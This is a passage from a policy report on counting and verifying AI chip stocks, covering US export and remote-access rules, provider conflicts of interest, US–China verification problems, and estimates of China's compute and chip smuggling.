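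The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, provided that someone files a report with BIS. The exemption relies on the provider to recognize a broad type of workload and notice if it changes, since chips used to rank videos could later be used to train a language model.

None of this produces a chip inventory. The nearest thing to one is a monthly report on advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exports to these countries now need a license, except when the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments. According to National Law Review, each report gives the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. This information is useful for recording receipts in a chip balance,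 but the reports don't include the chips a company already had or those it has since removed, and National Law Review's list doesn't include serial numbers. The reports also don't cover data centers in the United States.

An earlier BIS rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, allows some chip sales to China if the buyers check who uses the chips remotely. It limits the volume to half of what American customers receive. BIS therefore has to compare shipments to the two countries, but that comparison measures sales rather than the number of chips in place. The pending Chip Security Act would likewise cover only chips abroad.

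A court may also strike down parts of the November rule. BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit authority over remote access. The bill has not become law, so it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose the whole rule. In the rule's preamble, BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this as a retroactive ban that may surprise many companies.

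In November 2026, Nvidia told data-center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Nvidia's rule would let a data center with 10,000 H100s rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, but the data center would need a BIS license to rent them more than about 750.

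### The White House accord, Europe and Asia

Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The text quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) is about whether models behave as intended, and includes a promise to ensure that they don't hack into other systems. The accord does not cover chip stocks, and the quoted text contains no commitment to declare chips or admit inspectors to data centers.

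The signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) would also be the wrong group for a chip count, because Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle did not sign. Those three companies owned about 7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Nvidia's signature could be useful in a future agreement, since Nvidia has shipment records for most of their chips.

Under the accord, each company promises to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee receive the results. A chip inventory could use the same arrangement, with the auditor comparing the company's chip register with its suppliers' records. But a chip count would need common rules, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

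The European Union collects more information about data center sites than about the chips in them. Its energy-efficiency law requires most data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their power capacity and energy use every year. At CoreWeave's figure of 1,472 watts per GPU, 500 kilowatts would run about 340 AI chips, so the threshold is low enough to include many small clusters. But the reports don't show whether the machines are AI chips or ordinary servers, and sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission learns about large training runs but doesn't get a list of the hardware.

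China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to register with its internet regulator. In 2025, its industry ministry also announced a plan to give public computing resources standard identifiers and connect them by 2028. The plan is meant to make spare capacity easier to find and use, but the identifiers could also help officials locate compute. Neither China nor the EU appears to have a published law that requires a complete inventory of AI chips.

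Malaysia may soon collect more of the relevant information than either. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could then compare imports with power use, but they would also need records of exports and retirements to know how many chips remained.

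### When the provider is also the developer

A cloud company can report on its customers as an outside party, but if Google reports on Google DeepMind, or Meta on its own laboratory, the company is checking itself. Heim and colleagues anticipate this problem and insist that an AI company should not escape the rules by classifying its compute as internal.

All of Meta's chips and about half of Google's have no outside customer to compare records with. Together they add up to about 4.8 million H100e, or nearly a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025.

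The conflict of interest differs by role. Google has its own reasons to protect its models, so it should be a willing securer. It also needs accurate records to allocate chips among its teams, although those records may not separate training from inference as a verifier would want. As a verifier, it would have to report violations by its own researchers. As an enforcer, it would have to stop a training run that its executives had approved and that might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

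Ordinary cloud companies also have conflicts of interest. CoreWeave would presumably be reluctant to cut off its largest customer. Google and Amazon both supply Anthropic and have invested in it. Heim and colleagues mention that competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining such relationships in 2024.

Classifying customers' workloads could also give a provider an advantage over rival developers. Anthropic, for example, competes with Google DeepMind. If Google had to classify Anthropic's workloads for the government, its staff might learn when Anthropic was training a new model and at what scale. A law could require Google to keep its compliance staff separate from DeepMind, as banks separate advisers from traders, and let Anthropic report the more sensitive details directly to the government.

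The conflict is easier to manage when counting chips, because suppliers such as Nvidia and Broadcom have their own delivery records. It is harder to manage when checking how the chips are used. A government could make Google keep accounts as though DeepMind were an outside customer, with a record of each large allocation of chips. But Google would write both sides of those accounts, so an auditor would need direct access to samples of the hardware data, and probably to the data center itself.

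### Customers who use several providers

A developer can also divide its work among providers so that none of them sees the whole. The customer with 7.2 million H100-hours, enough for a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, could rent 1.2 million hours from each of six companies. Each company could then correctly calculate that the customer used less than 10²⁵ FLOP on its machines.

OpenAI already uses several providers for ordinary business reasons, so the practice is not suspicious in itself. Splitting a single training run among six companies is hard, because the chips have to exchange results over slower links. But a developer could run its experiments with one provider, generate training data with another and do the final training with a third. A law that limited the total compute behind a model would have to count the compute used at all three.

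The obvious remedy is for the government to add up the reports, because competing cloud companies have little reason to share customer lists and antitrust law may prevent them from doing so. This requires a reporting threshold well below the legal limit. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP and providers reported customers starting at a tenth of that, or about 140,000 H100-hours at peak speed, a developer would need more than 50 providers to do the same amount of work without appearing in any report. The government would also need to recognize a customer that uses several names, so reports should identify each customer's ultimate parent company.

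The November rule only partly solves this problem. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule combines capacity at "linked data centers" if the sites operate as a single pool. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators would seem to stay below the threshold at all three, despite renting 2,100 chips in total. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it is also unclear whether an operator must add together the chips it rents to separate Chinese customers.

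### Privacy and trade secrets

Many cloud customers would object if their provider inspected their work for the government. A hospital may store patient records in the same cloud that an AI company uses for training, and the AI company will want to keep its model weights and code secret. Heim and colleagues reply that providers can estimate how much compute a customer used, and probably for what broad purpose, without opening the customer's files, by using billing and hardware data that they mostly already have.

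That reply is convincing for patient records but less so for trade secrets. A competitor can learn a good deal about a forthcoming model from just the size and date of its training run. Providers could send reports only to the government and only above a threshold, but a leak or a subpoena could still expose them. The privacy objection is stronger for finer details, such as what data a customer used in training.

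A related worry is that checks meant for a few frontier developers will spread to everyone. Heim and colleagues would limit their scheme to very large providers and to customers whose workloads cost at least tens of millions of dollars. The November rule applies at a much smaller scale. At 2025 prices, 750 H100s cost about $23 million to buy, and renting them for a few months would cost far less. Since a data center can't know which customers have Chinese owners without checking, it may have to ask all of them.

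Foreign customers could also leave American providers if using them let the US government see what they were doing. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this might particularly affect sales to foreign governments, and that work could move to countries with weaker rules. They suggest that many countries adopt the rules at once, with common privacy standards. This is a reasonable answer if most countries with large data centers take part, but a country that acts first may lose business before the others follow.

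Most of these objections apply to reports on use. A chip inventory needs only the models, serial numbers and locations of the provider's own hardware, and no information about customers. Providers may regard the size and layout of their fleets as a trade secret too, since a rival could use them to estimate costs or expansion plans. But suppliers must already report product names and quantities to BIS every month for some shipments to Southeast Asia and Brazil, and a government could keep a domestic inventory equally confidential.

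## Why a rival state might not accept the count

A complete, confidential inventory of American chips would inform only the American government. China would have to take Washington's word for it.

### Evidence for a regulator and evidence for a rival

A regulator can demand a company's records, question its staff and prosecute anyone who lies. This works because the regulator and the company want different things. In an agreement between states, the government itself might cheat. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the Prover has to demonstrate compliance and the Verifier checks it. The Prover can be a government that constrains the companies on its territory, so a report from Google to the Commerce Department comes from the Prover's side, no matter how carefully officials have checked it.

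A report is evidence of compliance only if a cheating state would probably have sent a different one. If Google hides 20,000 chips from the US government, its chip balance may not add up, and officials will ask why. If the US government asks Google to hide them, officials will pass on a balance that adds up, and Beijing will receive the same report that an honest United States would have sent.

### Why companies might cover for their government

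The hyperscalers sell to the agencies that a rival worries about most. In December 2022, the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. Meta let American defense agencies use its Llama models in 2024. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties might have to cover it anyway. The report calls these assumptions pessimistic, but the first already looks realistic.

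A government could also order a company to misreport. Under American law, it is probably easier to order a company to withhold information than to lie, but leaving out one site is enough to make a declaration incomplete. The Securities Exchange Act requires listed companies to keep accurate books but exempts anyone cooperating with a national security agency under a written directive that the agency's head issues with presidential authority. The exemption covers bookkeeping and does not legalize fraud against investors, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably cite it. American negotiators would have the same complaint about China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires organizations to assist intelligence work and keep it secret.

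Deliberately leaving just 1% of the five hyperscalers' chips out of the count would hide enough compute to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two days.

### Matching records from several countries

One reply is that the US government does not control all the records, because companies in Taiwan and South Korea do much of the manufacturing. If each chip needs eight stacks of memory, hiding 20,000 chips means explaining 160,000 stacks in a foreign company's delivery records. To do that, the government would need help from people it can't easily give orders to.

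This makes a large deception much harder, but a small one could pass as ordinary waste. In the earlier example of a design with about 900,000 finished units, 20,000 chips are about 2% of production. A packaging plant could plausibly record that many as failed, so a verifier would have to inspect the failed chips too.

Beijing may also not see these companies as neutral. South Korea and Taiwan both rely on the United States for their security, and China does not recognize Taiwan's government, so giving Taiwanese records any official role would be awkward. Even a company from a neutral country can be secretly controlled by other states. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and rigged many of its products.

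The check could also weaken over time. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona, and if more of the supply chain moves to the United States, there will be fewer foreign records to compare. Chips that China designs and makes at home already leave few records abroad.

### Letting the rival choose the sample

Foreign or joint inspectors could test a register by checking a random sample of its entries, but each side would suspect the other of influencing which entries were chosen. Cryptographic commitments can solve this. A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so whoever made the commitment can later show that the data has not changed.

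Suppose a register has 500,000 entries. Each government secretly picks a number from 1 to 500,000 and sends the other a commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers and add them, subtracting 500,000 if the total exceeds 500,000. The result is the number of the entry to inspect. Neither government can steer the result, because each fixes its own number before seeing the other's.

The United States could also commit to every entry in its register at the outset and reveal only the entries that are sampled. Chinese inspectors would then learn the details of 299 chips instead of 500,000, and nobody could change the rest undetected. A data center with 10% of the chips would almost certainly appear in a sample of 299, while one with 0.1% would appear about a quarter of the time. The method therefore mainly conceals small sites, but the locations of large ones are hard to keep secret anyway.

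Inspectors still need to get into the building. The host will worry that they are spies and restrict their equipment, while the inspectors will worry that equipment supplied by the host is rigged. The dispute is worst at military and intelligence sites. If Washington exempts them, Beijing will assume that the missing chips are there. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors see less of it. They also suggest research into data centers built in containers. Inspectors could verify these before a military moved them, under continued monitoring, to an undisclosed location. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusing entry as a violation.

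### Interviews, whistleblowers and the size of the conspiracy

Baker and colleagues propose interviews with staff and confidential channels for whistleblowers, which can reveal what registers leave out. Both are relatively simple and have precedents. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. Better lie detectors might help with interviews, but governments could abuse them.

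The argument from numbers is that a large conspiracy can't last. If N people know the secret for t years, and each has a yearly probability p of exposing it, the chance that somebody does is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing a secret, 2,000 people keeping it for two years have a 98% chance of exposure, while 50 people have about a 10% chance. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many people must know about a violation, and for a hidden cluster that number may be smaller than it seems. Thousands of workers could make, ship and install the chips without knowing that anything was wrong, because recognizing the violation requires knowing both what is in the building and what the country declared.

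The value of p is just as uncertain, and the government can influence it. If p is 0.01%, the chance that at least one of the 2,000 people exposes the site is only 33%. Staff at a classified site already hold security clearances and can go to prison for talking, so an agreement would need to legalize reporting violations to the verifier, and staff would need to believe they could report safely.

History supports both sides. In 2013 a single contractor, Edward Snowden, exposed American surveillance programs that many people with clearances had kept quiet about. But the Soviet Union ran much of its illegal biological weapons program through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization with tens of thousands of employees, for about 15 years before Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989 and described it. If even 10,000 employees knew enough to expose it, that is one major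 disclosure in 150,000 person-years. At that rate, the chance that one of the 2,000 people in the example would expose the secret within two years is less than 3%.

The United States is a much more open society than the Soviet Union was, so American officials should expect leaks sooner. But Beijing would be unwise to rely on them, and Washington would have even less reason to rely on leaks from China. Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about personnel checks in general, which they consider quick to set up and useful alongside other methods but less suitable as an independent support for an agreement.

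### Six layers and a shared data center

Baker and colleagues combine these personnel checks with technical ones in six layers of verification, each meant to give largely independent evidence. A colluding state would attack each layer differently.

| Layer | What it would provide | What a colluding state might try |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what a chip did | Have the chip's designer build in a back door |
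| Devices on the network | Data exchanged between chips, to compare with declared uses | Connect chips through cables that bypass the devices |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Physical measurements, to compare with declared uses | Run decoy work or tamper with the meters |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Punish or carefully select staff |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Coach the people who know |
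| National intelligence | Evidence collected without the state's help | Conceal sites and plant false information |

If each of the six layers independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88% chance. But one state might defeat several at once. If it could disable all three technical layers with one trick, and all three human layers with one well-chosen team, the six would protect only as well as two independent layers, and the chance would fall to 51%. The benefit of adding layers depends on using devices, suppliers and people that the state can't control all at once.

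Chip security is the hardest part for a rival to trust. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished cutting-edge chip, and that the known techniques for trying would destroy it. China would see Nvidia as a supplier that might have built in a back door. Network devices and sensors can use older, simpler chips, which the two sides could make together or test thoroughly. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect the technical layers to be easy to circumvent until researchers have made substantial progress.

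The technical layers would also produce data that neither side wants to hand over. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that demonstrates compliance can also make a state less secure. Their solution is a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and guard together. If the United States were proving its compliance to China, it would work as follows:

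1. Chips or network devices in an American data center produce commitments to the code, data and models in use.
2. The United States later sends the actual code, data and models to the neutral data center in encrypted form.
3. The neutral data center checks that they match the earlier commitments.
4. It runs tests on them, including tests that China has kept secret, and releases only the results.

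China learns whether the work followed the rules but does not receive the model, and American developers can't prepare for tests they haven't seen.

Harack and colleagues designed this building to check how chips are used, but it could also help count them. Google could submit its register, and Broadcom and the memory makers could submit their delivery records. Computers there would compare the serial numbers and release only the mismatches, so no company would see another's inventory. Matching false records would still pass, so inspectors would need to look at actual chips.

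Deciding where to put the neutral data center would be difficult because the host country could seize it if relations broke down. A successful hack could also expose both sides' secrets. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. States could start counting chips much sooner, so for some years a rival might be able to check part of the count but very little about how the chips are used.

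### Inspecting chemical and nuclear plants

Private companies already admit foreign inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, each government collects declarations from its chemical industry and forwards them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which inspects some of the plants. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also controls chip exports, runs this system for private industry, so it has experience escorting international inspectors around commercial sites.

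Plants that handle chemicals with few uses outside weapons face stricter rules than ordinary ones. For one category of higher-risk plant, inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours. At lower-risk plants they give 120 hours' notice and normally stay for a day, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. To protect trade secrets, inspectors can analyze samples at the plant with software that identifies only chemicals relevant to the convention. The neutral data center applies the same idea to AI by releasing a result and keeping the underlying material private.

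Any member of the convention can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The host can cover sensitive equipment or turn off computer screens, an arrangement called managed access. As of 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection. The American law that implements the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A similar exception would make a chip count hard for China to accept.

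Nuclear inspections are more intrusive but apply unequally. In countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, the IAEA checks all declared nuclear material. The United States, China and the other recognized nuclear powers choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an AI agreement, have therefore never had to accept the full version of the system that AI researchers most often cite.

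The IAEA plans for governments that collude with their plants. In one scheme, two plants that have each lost material pass the same replacement stock back and forth before inspections. Inspectors can visit both plants at once or seal the material they have counted, and the same methods would work for racks of chips. Inspections can also protect secrets, as in 2004, when Brazil and the IAEA settled a dispute over the Resende enrichment plant with an arrangement that kept the centrifuge design hidden. Since 1991, Brazil and Argentina have had a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants.

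Inspecting AI compute would differ from nuclear and chemical inspections in several ways. A swab from a wall can reveal uranium enrichment that ended years ago, but a forbidden training run leaves no residue on a chip. Converting a chemical plant takes time and equipment, while an operator can switch chips to another task in minutes. Giving 48 hours' notice is therefore far too long for checking how chips are used, though it may be tolerable for counting them. The chemical convention also bans chemical weapons for every member, so no member government has a lawful chemical weapons program to hide from inspectors, whereas governments would probably keep using AI for secret military work under most AI agreements.

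Neither system has stopped a determined state from lying. Inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's chemical declaration for years after the country joined the convention in 2013. Enforcement would be even harder against the leading AI powers. The IAEA mainly refers suspected violations to the UN Security Council, as Baker and colleagues explain, and the United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions.

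### The American stock is easier to estimate

All five hyperscalers are American companies that publish their accounts, so a Chinese analyst can estimate how many chips they have, much as Epoch AI does. Fewer of the equivalent Chinese records are public.

Openness makes the United States more credible about its total. To hide 3 million H100e, it would have to distort the accounts of several companies and suppliers and explain the power consumption. But openness does little to rule out a small secret stock. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Google's compute alone is 1.6 million H100e wide. A secret stock of 20,000 H100s would cost about $600 million at 2025 prices, equal to 3% of the inventory Nvidia held at the end of that year.

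If information were the only consideration, the United States should be more willing than China to accept the count, because it would reveal less that was new and learn more in return. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A full Chinese declaration would help test that guess and show how well American export controls were working, which gives China a reason to refuse.

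But a limit on chips would also constrain the more transparent side more. Suppose that outsiders had a 60% chance of noticing 100,000 hidden chips in the United States within a year, and a 30% chance in China. American officials would then expect to be caught twice as often for the same violation, and would worry that only their side was complying. The United States also has more computing capacity to lose. This would make American officials less willing to accept limits based on declarations alone, though perhaps more willing to accept them in exchange for inspections in China.

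China would want something in return for accepting the count. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that looser chip controls were among President Xi Jinping's main requests in September 2026. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how exported chips are used could replace some country-wide bans. China might accept inspectors in exchange for better chips, but so far the United States has been moving toward tighter controls.

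### What the US–China dialogue has covered

The two governments now have a regular forum where they could discuss such a bargain. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks would cover risks and benefits, and that the two sides would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, was similar.

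None of the published accounts mentions counting chips, declaring data centers or inspecting them. Bessent said he expected that before the next summit the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgment in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Compute came up mainly as a grievance. The United States announced its remote-access rule on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

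Bessent said afterward that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. A chip count could not verify it. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as the hardest to verify of those they studied, even after five years of preparation.

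KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details. At the same briefing, he said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. If he enforced that, Washington could count future American chips more easily, but third countries would have fewer chips on their own territory that they could inspect without American permission.

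The incident channel might still help indirectly. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would probably also need technical staff. A chip declaration would need much the same arrangements, and the governments could try them out on incident reports, which would be less sensitive. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

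## State-owned and state-directed compute

An agreement would have to cover China's chips as well as America's, but outsiders know much less about who owns China's. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because little information about the country's computing infrastructure is public.

### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese companies had acquired about 1.16 million H100e through official channels by the end of 2025, up from roughly 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI estimates published by the New York Times and quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the country's compute source by source, using much of the same data. It attributes about 60% of the 1.16 million H100e to chips made by Huawei, 38% to Nvidia's and 2% to AMD's.

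The table includes the sources that the official figure leaves out. The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and the rest from ChinaTalk.

| Source | Estimate, around the end of 2025 (H100e) | Records outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips, official purchases | 460,000 | The sellers' sales records |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | Few |
| Chips from nine smaller Chinese designers | 200,000 | Few |
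| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 660,000 | Sales to the first buyer, often a front company |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,030,000 | The foreign owners' registers |

The total is about 3 million H100e, of which about 2 million are in mainland China. ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million (90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million) because it uses a lower smuggling estimate. A companion article reached nearly the same number by working backward from the needs of Chinese AI models.

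A verifier would have to count many more physical chips in China than these figures suggest. Leaving out smuggled and rented chips, ChinaTalk's figures imply about 4.4 million chips with a combined capacity of only 1.4 million H100e. The largest group is 1.5 million H20s, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China, and they add up to just 224,000 H100e. (H100e also understates the H20 for inference, where ChinaTalk thinks it may be better than an H100.)

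The Chinese government presumably has better figures. According to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article, an official speech put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is more than the official purchases in the table but less than those purchases plus the smuggled chips. However, *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives a national target for the same year of 300 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, so official totals are hard to compare.

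Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs data to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Official purchases and the median smuggling estimate together give a reasonably close figure for China, about 9% of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. The customs estimate was published in October 2026 and may include later shipments.

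### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 (90% interval). This range combines an estimate of chips leaving legitimate supply chains with an estimate of chips for sale on the Chinese black market.

The first estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro scheme and the Megaspeed case account for almost 90% of that computing power. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia found the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing. It also discounts the other cases, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China.

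The model then scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators have found 25% of diverted chips, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Dividing 282,000 by 25% would give 1.1 million H100e, but the discounts bring the median down to about 530,000. The detection rate is the largest source of uncertainty and could plausibly be from 10% to 80%.

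The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers import without a vendor, which Epoch AI puts at 18% of the total. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the first. The combined interval is narrower than either model's own, which is justified only if the models' errors are largely independent. They may not be, because the models share some cases and both rely on press reports.

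Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent either. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure and estimated 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined, while Epoch AI borrowed much of its vendor model from CNAS. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro charges became public, so another large case could change the estimates again.

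Trade records are a better outside check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would be enough to buy about 180,000 H100e. This gap supports the view that smuggling was large, but it covers only one route, and the records don't show how many of the servers contained AI chips.

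For a verifier, the width of the interval matters more than the median. The interval spans 1.3 million H100e, more than all the compute China acquired officially, so outsiders could not use the smuggling estimates to tell whether a Chinese declaration was complete. If China declared 300,000 smuggled chips, that might be all of them or a fifth of them.

Many of these chips probably belong to organizations that would not be on a list of large cloud companies. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and a sale of 2,400 chips reportedly went to a maker of electrical appliances. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found in procurement records that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the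 defense industry. The count is small, but it includes only chips named in the documents, and the orders were part of much larger contracts.

Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so owners who declare them may have little to fear from their own government. The greater risk would come from the US government, which could use the serial numbers to trace and punish suppliers. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips already in China, which American officials would find hard to accept while still prosecuting smugglers.

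### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Neither the official figure nor the smuggling estimate includes chips that Chinese companies use in foreign data centers. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and calls this the most uncertain part of its count. It added up plausible sizes for known projects and then applied a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The largest item is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. It considers rentals from neoclouds the least understood.

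ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is not very convincing, because the chips in a training run need fast links to each other, but the engineers supervising it can be on another continent. A reader of the article made the same objection and suggested that China's restrictions on exporting user data were a bigger obstacle.

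Rented chips are the easiest part of Chinese compute to count for stock verification, because they belong to foreign companies, are located in third countries and appear in Nvidia's delivery records. The owners' totals already include them, so adding ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e to the hyperscalers' 14.2 million would count Oracle's chips in Johor twice. Monitoring their use is harder, and the American remote-access rule of November 2026 could push Chinese customers toward smaller rentals from more providers.

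### Who holds the chips in mainland China

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of China's AI compute by owner, and Epoch AI leaves this for future work. The likely owners fall into four groups.

- **Private internet companies.** ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all run clouds and develop models. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that ByteDance has the most computing capacity of China's technology giants, because it bought Nvidia chips early and in large numbers.
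- **Huawei.** It designs AI chips, sells them, runs a cloud and owns data centers.
- **State telecom operators.** China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom sell cloud services in competition with the private companies.
- **Public computing centers.** Hanso reports that China had 14 national supercomputing centers and 60 "intelligent computing" centers in 2023. Local governments back many of the second kind.

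Outsiders can locate little of China's stock of Huawei chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's largest documented site, a campus in Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100e in November 2026. At the end of 2025, only one of its buildings was running, with about 19,000 H100e, or less than 3% of the Huawei chips in China. Epoch AI dated the buildings' openings from satellite images of cooling fans and parked cars, and used a local government notice to predict when the next building would open.

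Horinger supports about 476 H100e per megawatt, compared with 864 at Stargate Abilene in Texas. An analyst who applied Abilene's ratio to Horinger's power capacity would overestimate the site's compute by about 80%. Checks that estimate compute from power would therefore need separate reference figures for China, and these would change with each generation of Huawei chips.

Chinese compute is probably concentrated enough for company records to cover much of it. The research firm Bernstein expected Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba to spend $111 billion on data centers and other AI investments in 2026, a level of spending few other Chinese owners could match. But ownership of the rest is more scattered, because it includes public centers and buyers of smuggled chips. If China's five largest owners held 71% of the chips in the mainland, the same share that the American hyperscalers hold of the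 world's chips, about 590,000 H100e would be outside their records. If they held half, a million would be. Either remainder could supply dozens of clusters of 10,000 H100e.

The stock is also growing quickly. Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. If all of them were 910Cs, its stronger chip in 2025, they would add about 1.15 million H100e and double the official stock.

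### How much private ownership matters in China

The Chinese government can influence what private companies buy. After the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, and Nvidia's sales of it did not resume. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads the country's drive for self-sufficiency in chips. Companies must also allow Communist Party organizations to operate inside them. Since 2021, a state-linked investor has held 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board.

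State-directed compute can therefore be privately owned. The American government can also require companies to put defense contracts first, but Chinese companies have less chance of resisting such demands in court or in the press.

State control makes it easier to require a count of compute, but it also makes the count less credible. Beijing could probably compel ByteDance or Alibaba to submit a full register of their compute within months, but it could also tell them what to leave out.

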